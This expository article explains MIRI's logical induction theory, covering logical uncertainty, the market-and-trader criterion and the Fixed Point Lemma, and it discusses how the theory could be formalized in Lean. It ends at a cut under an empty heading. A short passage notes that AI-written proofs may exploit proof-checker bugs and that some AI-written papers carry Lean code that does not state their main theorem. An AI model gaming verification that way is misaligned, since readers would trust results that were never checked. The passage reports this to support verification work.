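# Logical induction: what it proves and what machine-checking it would take

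## Logical uncertainty, markets in sentences and machine-checked proof

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI safe. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, states a single condition that such a reasoner should meet, gives an algorithm that meets it, and derives dozens of theorems from it. The proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose and fill about fifty pages in the appendices alone. A proof assistant is software that can check such proofs step by step after someone rewrites them in a formal language.

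### Uncertainty about what is already settled

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the subject with the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although the definition of pi fixes the digit. Anyone who knows the definition has all the information needed to work out the digit, but nobody has the resources to do the computation in a reasonable time.

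Thinking can't reveal how an unseen coin fell, but it can help with the digit. Mathematicians often hold graded beliefs of this sort. For example, before trying any divisions, a mathematician can reasonably estimate the probability that a large number N is prime as 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

The standard rules of probability do not allow such beliefs. One rule is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). This holds because Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(B and not A), and when A implies B the first term equals Pr(A). Now let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", an example from Garrabrant and colleagues. If φ is true, a finite calculation proves it, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and the rule gives Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0, so neither case allows a probability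 of one tenth.

A reasoner that obeys these rules is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it believes. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, an assignment of probabilities obeys the rules and gives a theory's axioms probability 1 exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over the theory's models, the structures in which the axioms hold. Provable sentences hold in every model, so they also get probability 1. A reasoner that obeys the rules and accepts the axioms of arithmetic can therefore be unsure only about sentences that those axioms leave undecided.

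The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950. An obvious fix is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something similar in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found. A reasoner could follow the relaxed rule and still put 100% on both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it proved that the two exclude each other.

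### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues try to supply the missing guidance with a market. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices at which it will buy or sell, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a deductive process, in effect a slow theorem prover, keeps publishing theorems.

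Bad prices let other people make money. If φ costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and hold a pair that must pay a dollar, with no idea what φ is about. Patterns are worth money too. Suppose the reasoner charges 30 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at every large n. A trader who sells one share a day takes in 30 cents each time and, if sevens turn up at a rate of one in ten, pays out 10 cents on average. The gain continues until the price falls to about 10 cents. (The "if" is a real one: nobody has proved that pi's digits are evenly distributed.)

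Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this type, called Dutch book arguments, to justify ordinary probability. These arguments assume that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. That requirement is too strong for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can arrange a certain win. The weaker 2016 criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

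### Where the theory came from and what it leaves out

MIRI was interested in logical uncertainty because of AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a machine smarter than its designers, because the machine would meet situations that no test had covered. The designers would also need a precise account of the problem the machine was supposed to solve. Their model for such an account was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as search through a tree of moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but it is hard to explain why a chess heuristic works without referring to the tree. Any agent that works out the consequences of a plan, or the effect of running a program, is reasoning under logical uncertainty, but game theory and standard probability theory assume omniscience.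 In a companion report, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced that January, they wrote that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed.

This argument is weakest at the step from an ideal theory to a working machine that people can trust, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded that this step would have to wait until such machines existed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a more modest case. Some programs can read each other's source code and cooperate only when they find a proof that the other will cooperate too. Proof doesn't provide degrees of confidence, however, and an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to know how likely cooperation is before it finds a proof. A logical inductor, which is any reasoner that meets the 2016 criterion, gives that probability a precise meaning.

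MIRI's researchers started with a narrower problem. They wanted a reasoner that respected provable relationships between claims, such as two outputs of one program excluding each other, and also picked up statistical regularities, such as the one-in-ten rate of sevens. They could get either ability alone, but MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that getting both at once proved difficult. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to combine them.

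The finished paper lists seventeen properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient bookmaker can exploit it, and then proved that ten more follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning. No algorithm could have all seventeen. One of them is that belief in a general law approaches certainty as the reasoner checks more instances, which is incompatible with being computable and logically consistent in the limit.

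"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and calls the running time of its algorithm "abysmal". It compares the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods in statistics. The algorithm also does not select which questions to work on, and a user cannot direct it to a particular one, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

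Most of the theorems describe what happens as the days go to infinity. A theorem that a price tends to 1, for example, may give no bound on the price on day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computations, no program can compute a general timetable for this convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and margin ε, a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided φ is provable. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a day n and a whole number b such that n is later than f(φ, 1/b) and yet the price on day n is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not provable, then by another theorem in the paper its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds.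 The two searches would thus decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable, which no program can do.

### What a proof assistant adds

MIRI also warned in its announcement that the paper undoubtedly still contained "a number of bugs", and gave an address for corrections. Such bugs are normal in a long piece of mathematics. A paper proof persuades readers who can fill in the steps the writer left out, and sometimes the errors are in those steps.

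One example is the paper's proof of a basic theorem, that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. The short version of the proof is that if the price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and colleagues point out two flaws in this argument. Their rules require orders to vary continuously with prices, but an order to "buy whenever the price is below 40 cents" changes abruptly at 40 cents. Worse, a trader might buy and sell 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, making a profit each round while its possible losses grew without bound, which does not count as exploitation. The full proof smooths the orders and never lets the trader hold more than one share. Garrabrant and colleagues caught both problems themselves, but a proof assistant would have rejected the short version even if no one had noticed them.

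Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*; others include Isabelle and Rocq. A Lean user writes definitions, then a statement that uses them, then a proof, whose details are usually assembled by small programs called tactics. Lean's kernel, which is kept as small as possible, then checks the finished proof from scratch, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself cause Lean to accept a false theorem. Most users build on Mathlib, Lean's main community library of definitions and theorems, which has 2.5 million lines according to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

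Every proof rests on axioms. The Lean documentation lists three for everyday mathematics: statements that imply each other are equal, elements related by a relation are equal in the quotient by that relation, and a version of the axiom of choice holds. Together with Lean's built-in rules, these are very strong. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals is consistent, which is a mild strengthening of standard set theory by set theorists' standards. Logical induction deals in computable sequences of rational prices, so it should need much weaker assumptions.

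Someone partway through a long formalization can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept the statement so that work elsewhere can continue. But `sorry` uses an extra axiom that can prove anything, including false statements, so a project can compile even though a proof is missing. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* treats a proof as incomplete if the list contains anything beyond the three standard axioms.

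Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it, but the proof was wrong and exploited a kernel bug (Paulson 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Paulson, who acknowledges soundness bugs in the proof assistant Isabelle too, adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. In October, de Moura responded by shipping four additional kernels with Lean. One comes with a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent. This rules out a class of programming mistakes, although the official kernel checked that proof and the compiler could still introduce errors. Someone formalizing logical induction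 in good faith is unlikely to hit a kernel bug by accident. This is more likely if an AI system writes the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post from a blog about mathematicians using Lean, gives a two-line example. It defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. The definition compiles, but the claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would soon find the mistake, but a proof attempt would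 not expose a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove.

The post proposes four tests for any claim that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though it sometimes takes a lot of computing power. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a borrowed machine with 96 cores. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to check that the statements match, but in practice they sometimes don't. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean code included"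 could easily have assumed so. Long chains of definitions make this check harder. A reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what one recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups means.

An error in formalizing the logical induction criterion could make it too weak or too strong. A market meets the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. If a formal definition of "efficient trader" accidentally admitted only the trader who never trades, every market would pass, and the theorem that logical inductors exist would be true but worthless. If the definition admitted too many traders, there might be no logical inductors, and every theorem about all logical inductors would then hold vacuously. Proving the existence theorem and the theorems about how logical inductors behave, such as the one that their prices converge, from one shared set of definitions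 would guard against both extremes, because an impossible criterion would block the existence proof and a trivial one would block the proofs about behaviour. Smaller mistakes could still pass both checks, and only a reader comparing the formal definitions with the paper's would find them.

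## The logical induction criterion, definition by definition

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues take about seven pages to define the terms in this criterion. A proof assistant accepts a definition only if everything it refers to is already defined, so a formal file would start by defining logical sentences and end with the criterion. Several of the definitions can be formalized in more than one way. Some choices make later proofs harder, and a few change which markets satisfy the criterion.

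### Sentences and prices

The theory starts from a language of propositional logic, which builds sentences from indivisible atoms using "not", "and", "or" and "implies". For mathematics, the atoms are prime sentences. A prime sentence is either a plain statement about particular objects, such as "1 + 1 = 2", or a statement that begins with "there exists". "For every x, A" is shorthand for "there does not exist an x for which A fails", so it is the negation of a prime sentence. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2, and every x is greater than 0" therefore contains the prime sentences "1 + 1 = 2" and "there exists an x that is not greater than 0". Because propositional logic treats the second as indivisible, it cannot establish that "every x is greater than 0" implies "3 > 0", and that implication must be supplied separately as a theorem.

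This saves a lot of work in a proof assistant. A formal file can number the atoms and define a sentence as either an atom or a combination of shorter sentences, without quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") or arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm receives only statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true", and that the atoms could also be bits in a webcam image. The file would need first-order logic, which includes quantifiers, only for theorems about a particular theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

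A valuation gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. A pricing is a computable valuation with rational values, and a market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, a share of φ costs 75 cents on day n. Sentences that are written differently count as different, so φ and ¬¬φ ("not not φ") have separate prices, and the definition of a market does not require those prices to be equal. Garrabrant and colleagues want each belief represented separately to distinguish what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones if the sum has sixteen or seventeen of them.

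For the sequence to be computable, a single program must take n and φ and return Pₙ(φ). A formal file could include that program in the definition of a market, or omit it and add "the market is computable" as a hypothesis to the theorems that need it. The second option is better because exploitation depends only on the prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues define it for any sequence of valuations. For example, their proof that prices converge does not require running the market's program.

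The choice between rational and real prices is less clear-cut. *Logical Inductor Notation and Definitions*, a guide to the paper's symbols, explains that rational prices let a program compute a value exactly and then continue, although the limits of those prices may be irrational. The algorithm therefore needs rational numbers, and the theorems about limits need real numbers. A file could define everything over the reals and then prove that rational prices always lead to rational orders, or it could state the definitions once for any ordered number system and use them for both.

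### Published theorems and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ⋯. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "a rather barren notion" of deduction, since the definition does not require the sentences to follow from anything or to be consistent with one another.

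A world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the truth tables for "not", "and" and the other connectives, and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Plausible worlds can be mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process outputs something that settles "1 + 1 = 2", that sentence is false in some plausible world, because propositional logic treats it as an atom. There may also be a plausible world in which "every number is greater than 0" is true and "3 is greater than 0" is false. The theory uses these impossible worlds to represent a reasoner's ignorance, and each new theorem can remove some of them.

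The paper first defines a world as any assignment of true and false to sentences, consistent or not, and then picks out the worlds that obey the truth tables. In a proof assistant it would be simpler to let a world assign truth values only to the atoms and use the truth tables to determine the rest. This would exclude the inconsistent worlds, which aren't used in the definition of exploitation anyway.

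There are infinitely many atoms and so infinitely many plausible worlds, but a finite portfolio involves only finitely many atoms. A finite truth table over those atoms and the atoms in Dₙ therefore determines the portfolio's best and worst plausible values. A formal version would need to prove this lemma early, because the algorithm has to compute those values.

The process is complete for a theory Γ if the worlds that stay plausible on every day are exactly the truth-table-obeying worlds in which Γ's axioms hold. For PA, the axioms must include those of first-order logic, since propositional logic does not supply them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of logical induction, avoids this definition by taking Γ to be everything the process ever publishes. A formal file could define Γ the same way.

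### Orders that depend on prices

A trader's order for day n gives a number of shares for each sentence it trades, and each number may depend on prices up to and including that day. An expressible feature is a formula for such a number. Its ingredients are past and present prices, rational constants, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and a "safe reciprocal", 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. One example is

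max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)).

If φ costs 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, the expression equals 0.3. Its rank, the latest day whose prices it uses, is 7.

These few operations can be combined to produce others. Subtraction is addition after multiplying by −1, and the minimum of x and y is −max(−x, −y). Division by x is possible whenever x is known to stay above some positive constant. A trader can't use an order that switches abruptly to buying below 40 cents, but it can buy min(1, max(0, 100 × (0.40 − p))) shares, where p is the price. This buys a full share at 39 cents or less, half a share at 39.5 cents and nothing at 40 cents or more.

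A formal file could define a feature as a continuous function of the price history or as a piece of syntax. With functions, ordinary algebra is available at once, since a + b and b + a are the same function. However, a trader is a program, and a program can write down a formula but can't output a function. There are also too many continuous functions for any program to list. The syntactic version in Lean could look like this:

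```
inductive Feature
  | price (day : ℕ) (φ : Sentence)
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | add (a b : Feature)
  | mul (a b : Feature)
  | maximum (a b : Feature)
  | safeRecip (a : Feature)

def value (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℚ) : Feature → ℚ
  | .price n φ   => P n φ
  | .const q     => q
  | .add a b     => value P a + value P b
  | .mul a b     => value P a * value P b
  | .maximum a b => max (value P a) (value P b)
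  | .safeRecip a => 1 / max 1 (value P a)
```

The first part describes the formulas as trees, and the second defines the number each tree stands for, given a market P. Traders would write trees, and proofs would mostly be about their values. The method for setting prices relies on continuity, which then has a short proof with one case for each ingredient. A drawback is that a + b and b + a are now different trees with equal values, so statements such as the paper's remark that the features of a given rank form a commutative ring hold only for the values.

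A file that used plain trees would also admit fewer traders than the paper does. The format in the paper's appendix lets a trader name an intermediate result and reuse it, as in "v₁ := P₇(φ); v₂ := v₁ · v₁; v₃ := v₂ · v₂". Thirty squarings take about thirty lines in this format, but the equivalent tree contains more than a billion copies of P₇(φ), too many for a trader with limited time to write. Similar growth occurs in the convergence proof, where the trader computes its new holdings from a formula that mentions its old holdings three times, so the tree would roughly triple in size every day. Some algebra reduces the three mentions to one in that case, but including named intermediate results in the definition of a feature would be safer.

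### The cash term

A trading strategy for day n is an expression

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ,

where each φᵢ is a sentence and each ξᵢ is an expressible feature of rank at most n that gives the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling, and a trader may sell shares it does not own. The cash term c records what the order costs at the day's prices:

c = −(ξ₁Pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖPₙ(φₖ)).

Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, an order from the paper. The cost is 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = $2.47, so c = −2.47. What the order is worth depends on the world:

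| | "1 + 1 = 2" is true | "1 + 1 = 2" is false |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture is true | $0.53 | −$6.47 |
| Goldbach's conjecture is false | $1.53 | −$5.47 |

Before the process has published anything relevant, all four worlds are plausible. Once it publishes "1 + 1 = 2", only the two worlds in the left-hand column remain plausible, and the trader has a net gain whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

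Another strategy in the paper buys the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sells the other, each in an amount equal to the price gap. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 55, it buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of ¬¬φ for 8.25 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, which leaves a guaranteed profit of 2.25 cents.

A formal file should calculate the cash term from the rest of the order and not let the trader supply it. Otherwise a trader could submit the order T = 1, collect a free dollar every day and exploit every market. Proving the lemma that every order has a value of zero at the prices of the day it is placed would be a useful test of the definition. The file should also enforce the limit on rank, because P₈(φ) is valid syntax but would use the next day's prices in an order for day 7.

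A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out Tₙ in time polynomial in n. *Logical Inductor Notation and Definitions* stresses that this program takes only the day number as input, not the market's prices. It writes a formula with variables for the prices, and the market's actual prices are substituted afterwards. A formalization can therefore define the efficient traders before it mentions any particular market.

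### Exploitation

To find a trader's net worth on day n in a world W, add up its orders from days 1 to n, counting $1 for each share of a sentence that is true in W and nothing for the others. The trader exploits the market if the set of all its plausible net worths,

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is a day and W is plausible on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

In the paper's first example, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days, the trader has spent n/2 dollars and holds n shares. It is ahead by n/2 dollars in worlds where the sentence is true and behind by the same amount in worlds where it is false. Suppose the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. The trader's worst plausible net worth is then −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, its gain is n/2 dollars in every plausible world, and this grows without limit,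 so the trader exploits the market. If the trader instead bought shares of a sentence that the process never settles, a loss of n/2 dollars would stay plausible and also grow without limit, so the purchases would not count as exploitation.

In the second example, neither sentence is ever proved or refuted. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, paying $5 in total. The portfolio −5 + 10φ + 10ψ is worth −$5 if both sentences are false, $5 if exactly one is true and $15 if both are. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the first case is ruled out, so the portfolio is worth at least $5 in every plausible world.

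The paper leaves φ and ψ unspecified, but a suitable pair is "there exists a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA" and "for every number, it does not encode such a proof". The first says that PA is inconsistent and the second that it is consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the second, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and if its theorems are true, it cannot prove the first either. Their disjunction is an easy theorem of first-order logic but not a truth of propositional logic, because unpacking "for every" turns the second sentence into the negation of "there exists a number that does not not encode such a proof". The double "not" is inside the quantifier, so this is a different prime sentence from the first. The trader therefore has to wait for the process to connect the two.

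A single purchase of this kind does not exploit the market, since it can never be worth more than $15. If the trader can repeat it every day at the same prices, the guaranteed profit grows without limit.

Defining exploitation in Lean through the supremum, or least upper bound, of the set of net worths would be natural but risky, because Lean's functions must always return a value and Mathlib sets the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0. A safer definition states directly that there is an amount L that no plausible net worth falls below, and that there is no amount U that every plausible net worth stays below.

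### Which worlds count, and when

"No upper bound" means that for every amount B, there are a day n and a world plausible on day n in which the trader is worth more than B. The world can be different for each B. An easy mistake in formalizing this is to first choose one world that stays plausible forever, then require the trader's worth to grow without limit in that world.

The two versions disagree about some markets. Suppose the process refutes atom 1 on day 2, atom 2 on day 3 and so on, so that every atom turns out false. Let the market price every sentence at its true value from the start, so every atom is free. On day n, a trader takes n shares of atom n. The process has not refuted that atom yet, so the shares are worth n dollars in some plausible world. A day later they are worthless. The trader's net worth is never negative, and its highest plausible net worth on day n is n dollars,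 so it exploits the market by the paper's definition, even though its shares never pay out.

This market would pass under the one-world version. The only world that is never ruled out is the one in which all atoms are false, and the market's prices are the truth values in that world, so every trader's orders are worth zero there. The market fails the paper's criterion, even though all its prices are correct, because it gives probability 0 to claims that the process has not yet ruled out.

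Requiring unlimited profit in every plausible world would make the definition of exploitation too strict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence cannot fall to 0 in the limit unless the theory refutes it. Their proof uses a trader that buys one share of φ for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price of φ tends to 0, the trader ends up with arbitrarily many shares for less than a dollar in total. When φ is undecidable, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible forever. The trader's worth grows without limit only where φ is true, and where φ is false it loses up to a dollar. This counts as exploitation under the paper's definition but would not under the stricter one, so the stricter definition would make this proof fail.

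A different problem is that every market is a logical inductor if the deductive process contradicts itself. Suppose it publishes φ on day 5 and ¬φ on day 9. No world makes both true, so there are no plausible worlds from day 9 on, and the set of net worths contains only values from the first eight days. Those values have an upper bound because a trader can place only finitely many finite orders in eight days. No trader therefore exploits the market, even if it prices every sentence at 50 cents forever.

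The existence theorem in the paper covers every deductive process, including inconsistent ones, for which it is trivially true. The theorems about behaviour assume that the theory is consistent. The paper states this assumption once, at the start of its section on properties, but a formal file would have to attach it to each theorem that needs it, probably as the hypothesis that every day has at least one plausible world. Some proofs would then need a single world that is plausible on all days, which the compactness theorem for propositional logic supplies. Without the hypothesis, a theorem such as "the price of every provable sentence tends to 1" is false, because a market with every price at 50 cents is a counterexample.

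### How much time the traders get

The criterion requires that, relative to a given deductive process, every efficiently computable trader has either unlimited possible losses or limited possible gains. The remaining choice is whether to define "efficiently computable" as polynomial time or to leave the class of traders open.

If the market is to be computable and the theory is PA, the class cannot include every computable trader. Each day, the market's program separates the sentences that cost more than 50 cents from the rest. If PA is consistent, a classical result in logic shows that no program can separate all its theorems from all its refutable sentences. So every day some theorem costs 50 cents or less, or some refutable sentence costs more. A trader with unlimited computing time can run the market's program, search through proofs until it finds such a sentence, and buy or sell one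 share. It makes at least 50 cents when the deductive process settles the sentence, and it waits until then to trade again, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk.

Polynomial time is one of many limits that would prevent this. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because it has convenient closure properties, but said in 2017 that it "is not crucial to the definition". Restricting traders to time proportional to n² would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The construction would also work with linear-time traders, though some theorems about behaviour would fail.

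This favours a formal definition that takes the class of traders as a parameter. The existence theorem would then apply to any class that a program can list, and each theorem about behaviour would require only that the class contain the traders used in its proof. Most of the file could be finished before anyone settled how to express polynomial time in a proof assistant. But readers would have to check which class each theorem assumes, and the result would match the paper's only after someone proved that the polynomial-time traders meet all the requirements.

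### Building logic in through trading rules

Classical logic enters the definition through the plausible worlds, which give every sentence a truth value and obey the truth tables. Abram Demski's *Market Logic I* describes an alternative from an earlier draft of the theory, which gave traders special rights to exchange shares. For example, a trader could sell a fifth of a share of S and a fifth of a share of ¬S together to the market maker for 20 cents. If a full share of S costs 50 cents and one of ¬S costs 45, buying both fifths costs 19 cents, so the trader gains a cent. Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of $1, and similar rules can handle the other connectives.

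Demski's objection applies to both versions. The designers built classical logic into the theory, so it cannot serve as evidence that a good reasoner should follow classical logic or classical probability. In the example with φ and ψ, the trader's profit comes from worlds that give truth values to two sentences nobody will ever prove or refute. Someone who doubts that every sentence is either true or false has no reason to accept that the profit is real. Demski also reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "S or not S" always holds. In that version, the prices of S and ¬S need not add to $1.

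Demski's own proposal starts from a market in goods that are worth between $0 and $1 and need not be sentences. *Market Logic II* treats the exchanges that a market maker could always offer without risk as rules of inference. Betting against a good G works like negation and is worth $1 − G, so betting against that bet gives back G. "Or" and "and" each come in two forms. One form of "G or H" pays out whichever good has the higher price, and the other pays the sum of the two prices, up to $1. One form of "G and H" pays the lower price, and the other pays whatever part of the sum exceeds $1.

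If G is worth 30 cents, its negation is worth 70. "G or not G" is then worth 70 cents in the first form and a dollar in the second, so the law of excluded middle holds only in the second. But in the second form, "G or G" is worth 60 cents rather than 30. When all prices are 0 or 1, both forms agree with classical logic. Demski suggests reading the result as a logic of vague ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

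Neither post is ready for a proof assistant. Demski does not define a computable market, says the work was rushed, and has not shown when such a market would come to treat its goods classically. The exchange rules from the earlier draft would be easier to formalize, but they would require a new kind of transaction and a proof that they enforce everything the truth tables do. The paper's proofs use plausible worlds throughout, and truth tables are among the easiest things to define in Lean, so there is good reason to keep the truth tables in a first formal version.

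## Setting prices from which one trader cannot profit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one, an algorithm they call LIA. One of its subroutines, MarketMaker, sets prices against a single trader. Each day it receives the prices of all earlier days and the trader's order, which is a formula in that day's prices. It then finds prices at which the order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. This is possible because MarketMaker sets the day's prices after the trader has committed to a formula.

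### A sentence about its own price

Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day 7 is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express χ because the market is a program and Gödel's diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 30 cents, χ is true, so the trader buys a share that will pay $1 and gains 70 cents. At 60 cents, χ is false, so the trader sells a share that will pay nothing and gains 60 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price.

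A market could safely price an ordinary sentence at $1 or $0 once its truth value was known, but no price is safe for χ, because setting any price makes that price wrong. The trader could repeat the trade with a new sentence like χ each time the deductive process settled the last one, never risking more than 50 cents at once. If the theory allowed such orders, no market could meet the criterion.

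This is why orders must vary continuously with prices. A trader who switches continuously from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither. For example, it could order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares, limited to at most one share either way. It then does nothing at exactly 50 cents, which is the price MarketMaker looks for. A trader can make the switch a thousand times steeper, but MarketMaker can respond by computing the price to more decimal places. (The paper proves that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to 50 cents.)

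### The Fixed Point Lemma

The Fixed Point Lemma states that for any order and any past prices, there are prices for today at which the order is worth at most zero in every world, including inconsistent worlds that break the truth tables. These prices lie between 0 and 1 and may be irrational.

Suppose the order trades the sentences φ₁, …, φₖ. Write vᵢ for today's price of φᵢ, and xᵢ(v) for the number of shares of φᵢ that the trader orders when today's prices are v. The possible price lists form the cube [0,1]ᵏ. Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map on this cube:

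fix(v)ᵢ = max(0, min(1, vᵢ + xᵢ(v))).

The map fix adds the size of the trader's order to each price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that adding shares to dollars is odd, but it moves prices in the right direction, up where the trader is buying and down where it is selling. The map is continuous because the order varies continuously with the prices. The possible price lists form a cube, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. So there is a price list v with fix(v) = v.

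Consider any sentence φᵢ at those prices. If the trader is buying it, its price must be 1, because otherwise the map would have raised it. If the trader is selling it, its price must be 0. The order's cash term cancels its cost at today's prices, so its worth in a world W is

x₁(v)(W(φ₁) − v₁) + … + xₖ(v)(W(φₖ) − vₖ),

where W(φᵢ) is 1 if φᵢ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If xᵢ(v) is positive, then vᵢ = 1 and the bracket is at most zero. If xᵢ(v) is negative, then vᵢ = 0 and the bracket is at least zero. No term is therefore positive, which proves the lemma.

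### Small cases

A trader who thinks a sentence is 80% likely might order 0.8 − p shares at price p. The map sends every p to p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8, so the only price it leaves unchanged is 80 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

A trader who buys one share of a sentence every day, whatever the price, drives the price to $1. If the sentence is false, that price is badly wrong, but the trader does not exploit the market because it loses a dollar a day. MarketMaker sets prices without using the deductive process or any other information about which sentences are true, so the accuracy of its prices depends on the trader.

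One order can combine several opinions. If we add 3 × (0.4 − p) to the order 0.8 − p, the total is 2 − 4p and the fixed price is 50 cents, the average of 80 and 40 cents with three times as much weight on the 40. The adjustment map is now 2 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1. If we start at 0.6 and apply the map repeatedly, the price goes to 0.2 and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, never reaching the fixed price.

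The earlier trader who arbitrages φ against ¬¬φ trades at two prices, p for φ and q for ¬¬φ. The trader orders q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of ¬¬φ, so the map sends (p, q) to (q, p). A point is fixed exactly when p = q, whatever the common value.

### Searching for rational prices

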